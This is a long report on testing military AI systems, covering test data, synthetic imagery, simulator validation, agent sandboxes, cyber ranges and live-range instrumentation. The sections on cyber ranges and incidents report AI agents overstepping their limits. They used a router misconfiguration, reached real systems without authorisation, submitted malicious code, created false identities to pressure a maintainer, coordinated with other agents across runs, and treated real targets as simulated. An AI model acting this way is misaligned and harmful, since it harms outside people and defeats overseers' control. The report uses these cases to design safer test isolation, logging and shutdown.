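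Ukraine has mostly built its collections for developers. Livingstone reports that British companies can work with the Avengers data inside a secure perimeter but can't download it. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a similar environment, the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and validate algorithms. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that another training dataset, open to NATO and Ukrainian users, has taken in more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. A secure perimeter protects the footage from theft, but it doesn't hold any back for testing, and frames a company has trained on can't be used to test its model.

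In Ukraine's system, new combat footage keeps arriving, and the ministry delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting. The newest footage could serve as a sealed test set during that delay and go to developers afterwards. An army at peace could do the same with footage from exercises, though it would have much less footage and the enemy vehicles would be stand-ins.

### Covering the conditions

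A large collection can still miss important conditions. For example, conditions inside the drone's envelope can vary by height, camera angle, light, ground cover, concealment and vehicle type. If each of these six factors has four levels, such as heights of 100, 200, 300 and 400 metres, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Ten encounters with each combination would total 40,960.

Testers can reduce this number by covering every combination of two or three factors at a time.

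| Aim | Sets of factors | Combinations of levels to cover | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 15 | 15 × 16 = 240 | About 20 |
| Every triple | 20 | 20 × 64 = 1,280 | 64 |
| All six together | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The savings are possible because one encounter covers many combinations. A tank under netting, seen from 400 metres in low sun, also has a camera angle, ground cover and vehicle type, so that encounter covers 20 triples. A known mathematical design covers all 1,280 triples in 64 encounters without repeating any.

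The method assumes that two or three conditions together are enough to cause a failure. If the model fails only when a fourth condition is also present, such as one particular camera angle, the 64 encounters have a one-in-four chance of including the bad combination. The encounters also give rare conditions the same weight as common ones, so their average does not estimate performance in the field. Testers still need a random sample for that. They also need several encounters at each tested combination of conditions to tell a weakness from a chance failure. The Pentagon's operational test office has sponsored research on coverage, including the Coverage of Data Explorer, a project listed in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

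Testers then compare the design with the footage they have. Perhaps 40 of the 64 combinations are already in the archive, and a range crew can stage 15 more with its own vehicles and netting. The last nine, which might involve an enemy vehicle that nobody has captured, are candidates for synthetic data.

### How synthetic data is made

Synthetic data comes from a simulation or a model instead of a recording. In a military example, *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) combined several techniques because infrared images of small drones seen from the ground are scarce. They collected 2,000 background photographs from the web and kept 1,751. One AI model wrote a caption for each photograph, and a second model turned the captions into infrared-like backgrounds, of which 1,362 were usable.

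A script then used the 3D graphics program Blender to place up to three drones in front of part of a background, varying their position, the fog, the light and the lens. Finally, the team blurred some images and added sensor-like noise. This produced 20,000 images containing 29,945 drones. Nobody had to label the drones by hand, because the script had set their positions.

Radar images need a different method, because their appearance depends on how radio waves bounce off metal. Simulators calculate the reflections from a digital model of the vehicle, and the more physics they include, the slower they run. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports that Salsa, a fast simulator, made 21,600 images in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. Every simulator simplifies something, so *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with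 Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) uses two with different simplifications, Salsa and MOCEM. A model trained on images from both classified almost 88% of the real MSTAR measurements correctly, which is impressive for training on simulated images but still means that it misclassified about one in eight.

For the planning agent, synthetic data consists of documents, messages and database entries. Testers can invent a river, six bridges and a brigade, record the true load limits and fuel stocks, and generate reports that agree with those facts. They then deliberately add faults, such as an out-of-date survey, two scouts who contradict each other or a database that stops responding. Because they know the truth, they can check whether the agent relied on the bad survey. A language model can write hundreds of such reports with little effort, but they will probably be tidier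 than real message traffic, which contains abbreviations, gaps and typing errors. If the agent runs on the same language model, the reports may also be unusually easy for it to handle.

Synthetic data is most useful where recording is impractical. Some conditions are rare, and others are too dangerous to stage, such as an ambulance driving past a firing gun. Synthetic data also lets developers without security clearance work on an invented vehicle that presents the same difficulties as a classified one.

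### Checking synthetic data against real data

Synthetic data has to meet a higher standard in testing than in training. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) makes this point about medical AI, where test images have to represent the patients for the performance estimates to be accurate. Unrealistic test images produce a wrong score, whereas an unrealistic training image may still teach a model something useful, and a later test on real images will show whether it did.

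Looking at simulated images is a poor way to judge whether they are good training data. The radar study *X-Fake* (2024) ranked simulated images by several quality measures. For each measure, it trained one model on the higher-ranked half and another on the lower-ranked half, then tested both on real images. For some measures modelled on human vision, the model trained on the lower-ranked half performed better.

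Liiv and colleagues measured how far their synthetic infrared images fell short of real ones by testing detectors from three families on 3,000 real images. Detectors trained only on synthetic images did no better than those trained on 100 real ones, except for an older design that had learned almost nothing from the 100. Every detector did better when trained on the synthetic images and then the 100 real ones than when trained on the real ones alone. One reason for the gap is that real drones heat up unevenly. The variation in sharp thermal edges was over four times as great in real drones as in synthetic ones. The simulation also left out the automatic contrast adjustment that real infrared cameras apply. The team did not repeat its training runs, so small differences between detectors mean little. But the value of 100 real images explains why developers press for access to the golden data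 set.

#### Matched pairs

A more direct check compares real and synthetic versions of the same scene. Testers run the same model on both and see whether its answers change. *C-DFF* (2026), a study of driving software, also measures whether the model relies on similar parts of the scene in both versions. A drone model that recognises a real tank by its turret but a synthetic one by its unnaturally crisp shadow would get both right for different reasons. The pairs have to match closely in viewpoint, because a poor match makes the difference between real and synthetic look larger than it is. Existing collections may not allow such close matching. RarePlanes, an overhead-imagery set that *SDQM* (2025) uses to evaluate a quality score for synthetic data, covers 130 real locations but only 15 synthetic ones.

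Testers can also check one condition at a time. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) tests simulated low light by darkening well-lit images of pedestrians, adding noise according to the physics of the sensor, and pairing each result with a real photograph of a pedestrian in similar darkness. A detector performed about equally well on the simulated and real images, and a simpler way of adding noise gave a worse match. On at least one measure, though, the real and simulated results differed by more than the margin of error.

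For the drone, testers would calculate the gap in recall between real and synthetic images separately for each height, light level and type of concealment. An overall figure can be misleading. If recall for tanks is five points higher on synthetic images than on real ones at 100 metres, and five points lower at 400, the average gap is zero.

Testers want synthetic data mainly for conditions where they have no real images, so they can't measure the gap there. They can check nearby conditions and assume that the gap changes slowly, but they have little reason to expect that of learned models. A few real examples, even expensive ones, are a better basis for trust than that assumption.

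#### Do both sets pick the same winner?

An army choosing between four drone models may not need exact scores if a synthetic test ranks them correctly. Zhi and colleagues examined this in October 2026 with overhead drone images of civilian scenes. In their first case, they ran four AI systems on 76 real images of road debris and 200 synthetic ones, which they made by having an image generator add debris to real drone footage.

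All four systems scored lower on the synthetic images, with F1 (the combined score of precision and recall) falling by 0.076 to 0.205. Their order stayed the same, and the best system came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set. The synthetic images reproduced the systems' errors less faithfully, and one system's false alarms rose from about two per image to ten. A tester could have used the synthetic set to identify the best system but not to predict how many false alarms an operator would face.

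The second case went wrong. Four detectors for people and vehicles ran on 1,610 real images and on 446 synthetic ones from a different generator. The scores below are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, with ranks in brackets.

| Detector | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 (1st) | 26.37 (4th) |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 (2nd) | 39.12 (1st) |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 (3rd) | 31.37 (2nd) |
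| YOLOv8m | 18.25 (4th) | 31.23 (3rd) |

The best detector on real images came last on synthetic ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 2.2 points separate the four detectors on real images, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate margins of error for this case. The two sets also showed different kinds of scene, so the generator may not fully explain the change in ranking.

A separate comparison with real images of the same kinds of scene found that the synthetic images had too few small objects. In the water-rescue scenes, only 0.35% of synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of real ones. This would matter a great deal to a drone unit, because a test with so few distant targets would overstate the performance of any model that has trouble with them.

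#### Shared blind spots

A synthetic test overstates a model's performance most when the same generator produced the training data. In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026), a study of factory work, a model trained only on synthetic images found 98.5% of the objects in held-out synthetic images but only 75.5% of those in real ones. The developers had split their data properly, but both parts came from one generator, so whatever it left out of the training images was also missing from the synthetic test. If a contractor's generator never puts mud on tanks, the contractor's synthetic test will not show whether the model misses muddy tanks. Testers can reduce this risk by using a generator from another supplier, but both generators may still omit the same things.

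### Data rights

Testers can do little of this without access to the data and the model, and their access depends on the contract. If a company keeps the rights to the footage its drones record, or to the labels its staff add, the government may be unable to use them to test a competitor's product. The contract also has to let testers run the model themselves.

Chad Bieber of the CDAO told the 2022 workshop that testers can't always see what goes into and comes out of an AI component inside a larger system, and that adding instruments later might change how the software works. The original contract should therefore require logging of inputs and outputs.

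Checking for leakage requires some knowledge of the training data, which companies often treat as a trade secret. A contract could require the company to give testers digital fingerprints of its training images to compare with the sealed set. That won't work for the planning agent if its language model comes from a supplier that does not disclose its training text. Writing new test documents after the model's release and keeping them offline is safer.

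### The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability

The Pentagon's main attempt to provide common tools for this work is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of software libraries that any military programme can use to test AI models. According to the CDAO briefing, JATIC was needed because programmes were paying for their own test tools but wanted central support, and many testers lacked experience with AI.

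As of February 2024, several JATIC tools dealt with the steps described above. Terminus splits data into training, validation and test sets while keeping subgroups balanced. RealLabel uses a model's answers to find probable labelling errors. Another library measures how similar two datasets are and checks whether data has drifted over time. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to imitate a real sensor. Other tools attack models or turn results into standard reports.

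JATIC covers only models, so it does not test a whole drone with its operator. It began with image classification and object detection, so it would be much more useful for the drone's recognition model than for the planning agent. The 2024 list contains tools but no test data, so each programme still needs its own sealed test set.

CDAO's web page *Testing and Evaluation* still listed JATIC among its resources in July 2026, but the office itself has been less stable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the Pentagon moved CDAO from the Deputy Secretary's direct supervision to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. That puts JATIC under the official who sets policy for developmental testing, which could help its adoption. GAO also found staffing problems in CDAO's work on responsible AI, which includes testing. *Pentagon AI oversight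 office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the ten authorised posts there were filled in February 2026.

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a broader tool, a test harness that could assess any AI system, including on classified networks and networks with no outside connection. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, which also covers tests of people working with AI. Unlike JATIC's 2024 list, the request includes test content as well as software. The agencies asked for government benchmarks, a method for maintaining them, and "gaming resistance".

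## Simulated ranges and sandboxes

A stored image doesn't change in response to a model's output. In flight, an operator who sees a box labelled "tank" may turn the drone for a closer look, and the next frames then show the vehicle from another side. The planning agent also affects what it is tested on, because it picks its own sources. Testing either system in use therefore requires surroundings that respond to it. A live range provides them, but few programmes could afford thousands of trials there. A simulated range, a software environment that may include real hardware or operators, can run those trials cheaply, although it is hard to know how far to trust the results.

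### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Testers classify tests by whether the people and equipment are real or simulated. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, as pilots do in a flight simulator. In a constructive test, software simulates both the people and the equipment, as in a computer wargame that runs without players. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists combining the three types among its best practices, along with extensive use of simulation.

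That guidebook covers systems that act independently in the physical world. It excludes automated tasks on human-operated systems and decision aids that take no physical action. On a strict reading, it covers neither the drone, whose operator makes the decisions, nor the planning agent. Its methods still suit the drone, but the agent needs a different kind of range.

One test can combine all three kinds. For example, a real drone can fly over an empty field while software draws tanks into its video feed. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the operational test office's fiscal year 2025 reporting, calls for better tools for inserting virtual threats into live tests. It also calls for ranges to calculate, in real time, what simulated weapons would have done to the live aircraft taking part.

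### Software and hardware in the loop

A component is "in the loop" when it receives simulated inputs and its outputs change what the simulation does next. Testers can replace the drone's simulated parts with real ones in stages.

| Trial | Real parts | Simulated parts | A fault that can first appear here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Recognition model and flight software, on an ordinary computer | Camera images, airframe, weather, tanks | A box jumps from one tank to another as the drone turns |
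| Hardware-in-the-loop | The same software on the drone's own computer | Signals from the camera and other sensors | The small processor drops frames, so labels arrive late |
| Live flight with inserted targets | The whole drone, the air, the operator | The tanks | Vibration blurs the video |
| Live flight with real targets | Everything except the enemy | None | Real netting breaks up a tank's outline in a way the simulator missed |

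Testers can finish software trials quickly by running hundreds of copies at once. Trials on the drone's own computer take longer because they run in real time. One test bench running day and night completes 144 ten-minute encounters a day, so it would need about three weeks for the 2,995 trials that support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

### The call for a synthetic range

DOT&E says live testing falls short because of range safety, security, cost and logistics. It recommends that the Pentagon invest in a "credible synthetic range capability" for autonomous systems, with software and hardware in the loop and realistic operational conditions. It also says it intends to develop lasting test resources that officials can accredit for use across the department, which would bring the United States closer to a common national range.

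A simulator is considered credible after a formal process. Testers verify and validate it much as they do a weapon, checking its code against its design and its results against the real world. An official then accredits it for a stated purpose. A simulator good enough for comparing a drone's search patterns may be useless for predicting how often the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, so even accreditation that covered all users would require a separate decision for each use.

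DOT&E reports that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States is developing validated, detailed models of those weapons. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

The Pentagon has large simulators, including the Joint Simulation Environment. DOT&E wants the Navy and Air Force to add aircraft, emitters and weapons to it so that it can represent the first night of a war against a major power. Live ranges cannot stage that fight, partly because they have too few threats and partly because rehearsing in the open would reveal too much.

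Simulators also need data from live ranges. DOT&E asks for longer missile corridors and full-size targets partly because they would supply data for validating simulations. In a 2024 study of digital engineering, the Defense Science Board similarly says that digital tools can reduce physical testing that is slow, expensive, dangerous or revealing to an adversary, but cannot replace real-world tests of complex phenomena. The board adds that these tools also give attackers more targets. Someone who secretly altered a simulator's model of a tank could corrupt every result that depended on it.

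#### Wallin's proposal for common tools

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors "common, validated modeling and simulation tools". These could include models of terrain, weather, friendly forces and enemy threats. Wallin wants programmes to stop building their own tools, which wastes money. Common tools would also let the Army compare drones from two companies without wondering whether one was tested in an easier simulator.

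A common simulator would also give every contractor the same blind spots and a strong incentive to tune their products to it. Testers could reduce both problems by keeping the official scenarios secret and by checking the leading candidates in a second simulator that contractors have never used.

Two of Wallin's other recommendations would make simulation more useful. First, contracts should require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not face "hidden AI". A tester who doesn't know that a tracking function is learned will not think to vary the conditions that might disrupt it. Second, safety rules for tests should recognise that uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. If that made live flights easier to arrange, testers would have more real results to check the simulator against.

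### How a simulator earns credit

Such checks matter because success in a simulator can be weak evidence of real-world performance. Wallin recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that DARPA's dogfighting AI easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. Without flights in real aircraft, nobody could know how much of that margin came from the software and how much from the way the simulator modeled air combat.

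Testers can measure the value of a simulator by pairing its results with live ones. Suppose they stage 100 live encounters with tanks under netting, choosing heights, camera angles and light at random from the drone's mission envelope. The model finds the tank in 50 of them. The testers then recreate each encounter in the simulator, where the model also finds the tank in 50. The live and simulated results agree in 90 of the 100 pairs. This gives a correlation, ρ, of 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the simulator does not predict the live results and 1 means it predicts them perfectly.

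Next, the testers run 10,000 more simulated encounters from the same envelope, and the model finds the tank in 45%. The simulator scored 50% on the paired encounters, so those 100 were probably easier than usual. The testers lower their live estimate to allow for this. They multiply the five-point difference by 0.8, because the simulator is an imperfect guide, and arrive at 46%. In general,

estimate = Y − b(Xₚ − Xₐ)

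where Y is the average live result, Xₚ is the simulator's average over the paired encounters, and Xₐ is its average over the additional runs. The multiplier b controls how much the testers trust the simulator.

With so many additional runs, Xₐ has almost no random error. If σ_Y and σ_X are the standard deviations of single live and simulated results, the variance of the estimate over n pairs is close to

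(σ_Y² − 2bρσ_Yσ_X + b²σ_X²) / n

This variance is smallest when b = ρσ_Y/σ_X, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Live trials alone would give σ_Y²/n. Each live trial is therefore worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) trials without the simulator. In the example, the standard error falls from five percentage points to three. Achieving that without the simulator would take about 278 live trials.

| Correlation with live results | Value of each live trial |
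|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

A poor simulator therefore adds almost no information, however many runs it produces. The figures in the table are also upper limits. With only 100 additional runs instead of 10,000, a correlation of 0.8 would make each live trial as informative as about 1.5 live trials without simulation.

The method tolerates some kinds of error. If the simulator's scores are ten points too high everywhere, both averages rise by the same amount and the difference between them does not change. Correctly predicting which encounters are hard matters much more than getting the overall score right.

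Agreement between live and simulated results can be misleading, though. Suppose the model finds 95% of tanks on the range and 95% in the simulator, but its misses in one are independent of its misses in the other. The results will agree about 90% of the time, as in the example, but their correlation is zero, so the simulator gets no credit.

Testers also need enough pairs to measure the correlation. Suppose they record the distance at which the drone first finds each tank, and 20 pairs give a correlation of 0.8. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.55 and 0.92, so each live trial could be worth as few as 1.4 trials or more than 6. The testers should not use the same pairs to adjust the simulator beforehand, because that would make the correlation look higher than it is.

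### Where the credit runs out

The calculation corrects a live average, so it works only where one exists. If every pair comes from farmland in daylight, testers know how the simulator's errors behave only in those conditions. The simulator may overestimate performance in snow at night by forty points, and running more simulations of snow will not reveal the error. Richard and colleagues require the test to match the field, and that requirement also covers the system itself. A retrained model, for example, may fail on different tanks from its predecessor, so testers need new pairs before they reuse the old correlation.

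A high correlation across the whole envelope can also hide a weakness in part of it. Suppose the model nearly always finds tanks from a height of 100 metres and nearly always misses them from 400, both on the range and in the simulator. Height alone will produce a strong correlation, but the simulator's results at 300 metres may not predict which encounters at that height succeed on the range. In that case, the simulator helps estimate the average over all heights but doesn't support a claim about 300 metres.

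Rare failures are even harder to assess with a simulator. If the drone completes 300 live encounters without missing a tank, the live results don't vary, so their correlation with the simulator's predictions is undefined. A simulator is therefore most useful for measures that vary from trial to trial, such as detection distance, and least useful for claims of very high reliability, which need the most live trials.

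The calculation also requires simulated runs that reflect the conditions of use. The Institute for Defense Analyses doubts that testers of autonomous systems will know the right mix of conditions, even before an adversary interferes. This is a serious objection to any single overall score, but testers can partly avoid it by reporting results for each condition separately. A commander who expects more dusk patrols can then give the dusk results more weight.

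IDA nevertheless considers simulation essential, mainly for exploring how an autonomous system makes decisions. Testers can use software to search thousands of simulated encounters for the points where the drone's behaviour changes. The search might show that recognition fails when the sun is low behind the vehicle. The testers then stage that encounter on a live range, and if the real drone fails too, the fault is real regardless of how well the simulator's results correlate with live ones. If the search finds nothing, the drone may still have faults, because the simulator may leave out whatever causes them.

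### Sandboxes for agents

The planning agent needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can act without affecting anything outside. The sandbox should contain the agent's four databases, its search tools, messages from scouts and the delays of a real headquarters. Testers can also feed the finished plan into a constructive simulation, in which a simulated brigade tries to cross the river. That would reveal problems such as a traffic jam at the bridge, but if three plans are all sound, which one performs best might depend mostly on the simulation's assumptions about combat.

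Making a sandbox more realistic can make it less isolated. Connecting the agent to the real logistics database would give it real fuel data, including late updates and typing errors, but one mistaken command could reserve fuel that a real unit needs. A copy of the database is safer, and testers can keep it realistic by replaying a day's recorded updates. Even a sandbox disconnected from the internet could still reach real units' databases and mail through a classified military network.

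#### What happened to a hard cyber range

Cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defence, have the same design problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses them to measure how well AI agents can hack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

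The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. It has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

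A range that a model always beats can no longer measure that model's improvement. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This result supports a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, and the next model cannot score higher. Time and cost still distinguish the two models that have beaten the range. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Designers of a military range should record such measures from the start and begin building the next range before models beat the current one.

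Zero Energy also had a setup error. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the range, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is still impressive, but the models had a better starting position than the designers intended. A range is software and needs testing too. Before a trial, a team could try every connection between the range's machines and compare the ones that work with the intended map.

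Other gaps made the network easier to attack. It had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI defenders to notice an intruder and respond. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked recent security updates. The models also ran without their developers' safeguards against misuse. But a human guide, a bigger budget or better supporting software might have helped them do even more.

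A test report should list such gaps and state whether each one probably raises or lowers the score. For a military system, the missing defenders matter most. An agent that can take its time in a quiet network may behave quite differently when someone is cutting its connections. DOT&E wants cyber ranges to generate both neutral and malicious traffic, which would help but would not by itself provide an opponent who responds to each move.

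### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026 a different AISI test affected people outside the test. To compare two cyber ranges, the institute ran seven models on a hacking challenge, for 122 runs in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

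In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandboxes, because the institute had left access open. The institute published a further investigation in October, on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic counts nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

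Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests that a single partner had built. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and that it notified the agencies. Some of the cases came from ordinary internal use, so a model may also act beyond its task outside cyber tests.

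#### Isolation

AISI gave agents internet access on purpose and Anthropic's partner did so by mistake, but in both cases nothing in the network prevented the agents from reaching outsiders. Telling an agent that it is offline does not block its connection. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, similarly warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

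Testers could log in to the planning agent's sandbox with the agent's permissions and try to reach an outside address, the real logistics database and another unit's mail. Every attempt should fail. They should repeat the check after each change to the setup, since a single misconfigured setting can break the sandbox's isolation.

Runs also need to be isolated from one another. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This is a statistical problem as well as a safety one, because trials are no longer independent when agents in one run help those in another. Wiping the sandbox between runs removes such traces only if agents could not leave them anywhere else.

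Finally, testers should check that the task has a solution. In some of the AISI runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to behave this way, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Before the test, a staff officer could work through the river-crossing problem using only the tools and permissions the agent will have.

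#### Logging

Anthropic's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and used an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer, and they contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

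Much of that work would have been unnecessary if every run had included a reliable log of its network access. A sandbox should record connections at the network level, where the agent cannot alter the log, and store the log with the agent's full transcript. Testers could then list within minutes every run that reached an outside address.

An agent's own account of whether it is in a test is unreliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence,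 even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a test. If the planning agent gives an unauthorised order in a sandbox, its developer should not be able to dismiss the result because the transcript mentions an exercise.

#### Stopping a test

AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, but that alert came on 28 July, and the agents' actions had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No monitoring covered the evaluation itself, which limited the value of being able to stop it quickly.

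The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and has since resumed most of its work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring of tests. The Australian guidance adds that testers should give agents short-lived, quickly revocable credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

A test plan for the headquarters agent could set two levels of response. The sandbox would block and record an attempt to open an unlisted database, because an agent may do that by mistake and stopping each time would ruin many runs. An attempt to contact anyone outside would end the run at once, cut the network connection and preserve the agent's memory for study. Even a perfect shutdown can't undo what an agent has already done outside the sandbox. After the AISI incident, the institute and GitHub, the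 website that hosted the targeted project, had to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

### The sandbox task force

Section 1534 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon's chief AI officer to set up a task force by 1 April 2026 to coordinate the department's sandboxes. The task force's chair had to brief Congress on its goals by 1 August, and the task force ends on 1 January 2030. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025).

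The law defines an AI sandbox as a secure, isolated computing environment where people with varying technical skill can experiment, train, test and develop without affecting operational systems. The task force must identify what users across the Pentagon need, list the sandboxes that already exist, and match those sandboxes to the needs. It must also seek savings through department-wide licences and publish guidance for users. Where possible, it must speed up the security approvals a computing system needs before use.

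This work could give the services common tools, so a brigade staff that wants to try a planning agent might no longer have to build its own environment, but it would not give them common tests. The statute's stated aims include familiarity with AI and faster adoption, and it does not require the task force to set measures or pass marks. The required members are AI, information technology and communications officials. The chair may add others, but the statute does not require anyone from the operational or developmental testing offices.

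The definition requires isolation, but none of the listed duties covers checking that isolation, logging what agents do or stopping a run. The task force could add these requirements to its common architectures and user guidance without new legislation. It would also need to keep them in place while meeting its duty to speed up security approvals, because skipping the connection checks to save time could repeat the mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents.

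## Live ranges, from fixed sites to portable kits

Testers need live results to check a simulator against, and in 2023 the United States had trouble getting them for autonomous systems. Participants in that year's Pentagon workshop on testing AI concluded that none of the national ranges was "ready or willing" to test full autonomy realistically. They blamed safety requirements and the rules for controlling test assets (the vehicles and other equipment in a trial). Such rules work well when a driver can stop the vehicle, but a fully autonomous vehicle has nobody at the controls. The drone in the running example is easier to accommodate because its operator makes the decisions, but a version that searched a valley on its own would not be.

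A workshop reached this judgement in 2023, and officials have since acted on it. In *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems*, DiNardo (2024) reported that the Pentagon was turning to kits that bring the instruments to the system. The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees spending on the main US ranges, has invested in sending new AI software to vehicles by radio, managing test data automatically and supplying computing power on demand.

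In September 2025, the Department of Defense described the test infrastructure as outdated in its guidebook on autonomous systems. Ranges lacked automated tools for evaluating how autonomous systems behave, as well as the computing power and storage to run them. Individual programmes had built most of the few suitable tools for their own use. Programme managers could not yet use the guidebook to find ranges and laboratories with the right equipment, but the department planned to add a guide to these in a later edition.

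### What a live range has to record

Suppose the drone flies past 100 tanks on a range and its operator reports 60 of them. Engineers can't tell from the score alone what to fix. With good records, testers might find that 90 tanks were recognisable in the video, that the model drew a box around 80 of those, that 72 of the boxes reached the operator in time, and that the operator accepted 60. Engineers would address the first loss with a different flight path, the second with more training images, the third with a better radio link, and the last with changes to the display or the operator's training.

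Separating these losses requires six kinds of records. The table's right-hand column draws on the 2025 guidebook and DOT&E's list of shortages for fiscal year 2025.

| Record | What it settles for the drone | Shortage reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | Whether the box contained a tank | Ranges do not collect position data consistently |
| What the sensors saw | Whether the tank was visible in the frame | Data from inside vehicles is also inconsistent |
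| Internal decisions | Whether the model missed the tank or later software dropped the box | Few tools exist for recording them |
| Signal conditions | Whether jamming delayed the video | Ranges need mobile radio recorders and more emitters |
| Operator actions | Whether the operator saw the box and rejected it | Equipment for testing people with autonomous systems is undeveloped or in its infancy |
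| Effects on the mission | Whether the patrol found the armour in time | Ranges need lasting stand-ins for uncrewed systems, and instrumented places to run them |

These records need synchronised timestamps. If the clocks on the tank's tracker and the drone's camera differ by half a second, a tank moving at 10 metres a second appears five metres from its true position. A tester could then mark a correct box as a miss.

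The newest item to record is the vehicle's internal decisions, a practice the department calls cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build logging into the vehicle to capture its sensor readings, its picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each action. This can help testers tell whether a failure came from a coding error, too little training data or a faulty sensor. It also produces a great deal of data, adds cost, and may still not explain why a learned component behaved as it did. For example, a log can show that the model's confidence that an object was a tank fell from 90% to 20% between two frames, but not the reason for the drop.

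Signal conditions matter in AI tests because a jammed link and a bad model can look identical to the operator. DOT&E wants mobile recorders that testers can place beside radars, radios and jammers, so analysts can later reconstruct which signals were present. It also wants more emitters of more types, since a range with one jammer cannot reproduce a battlefield crowded with signals.

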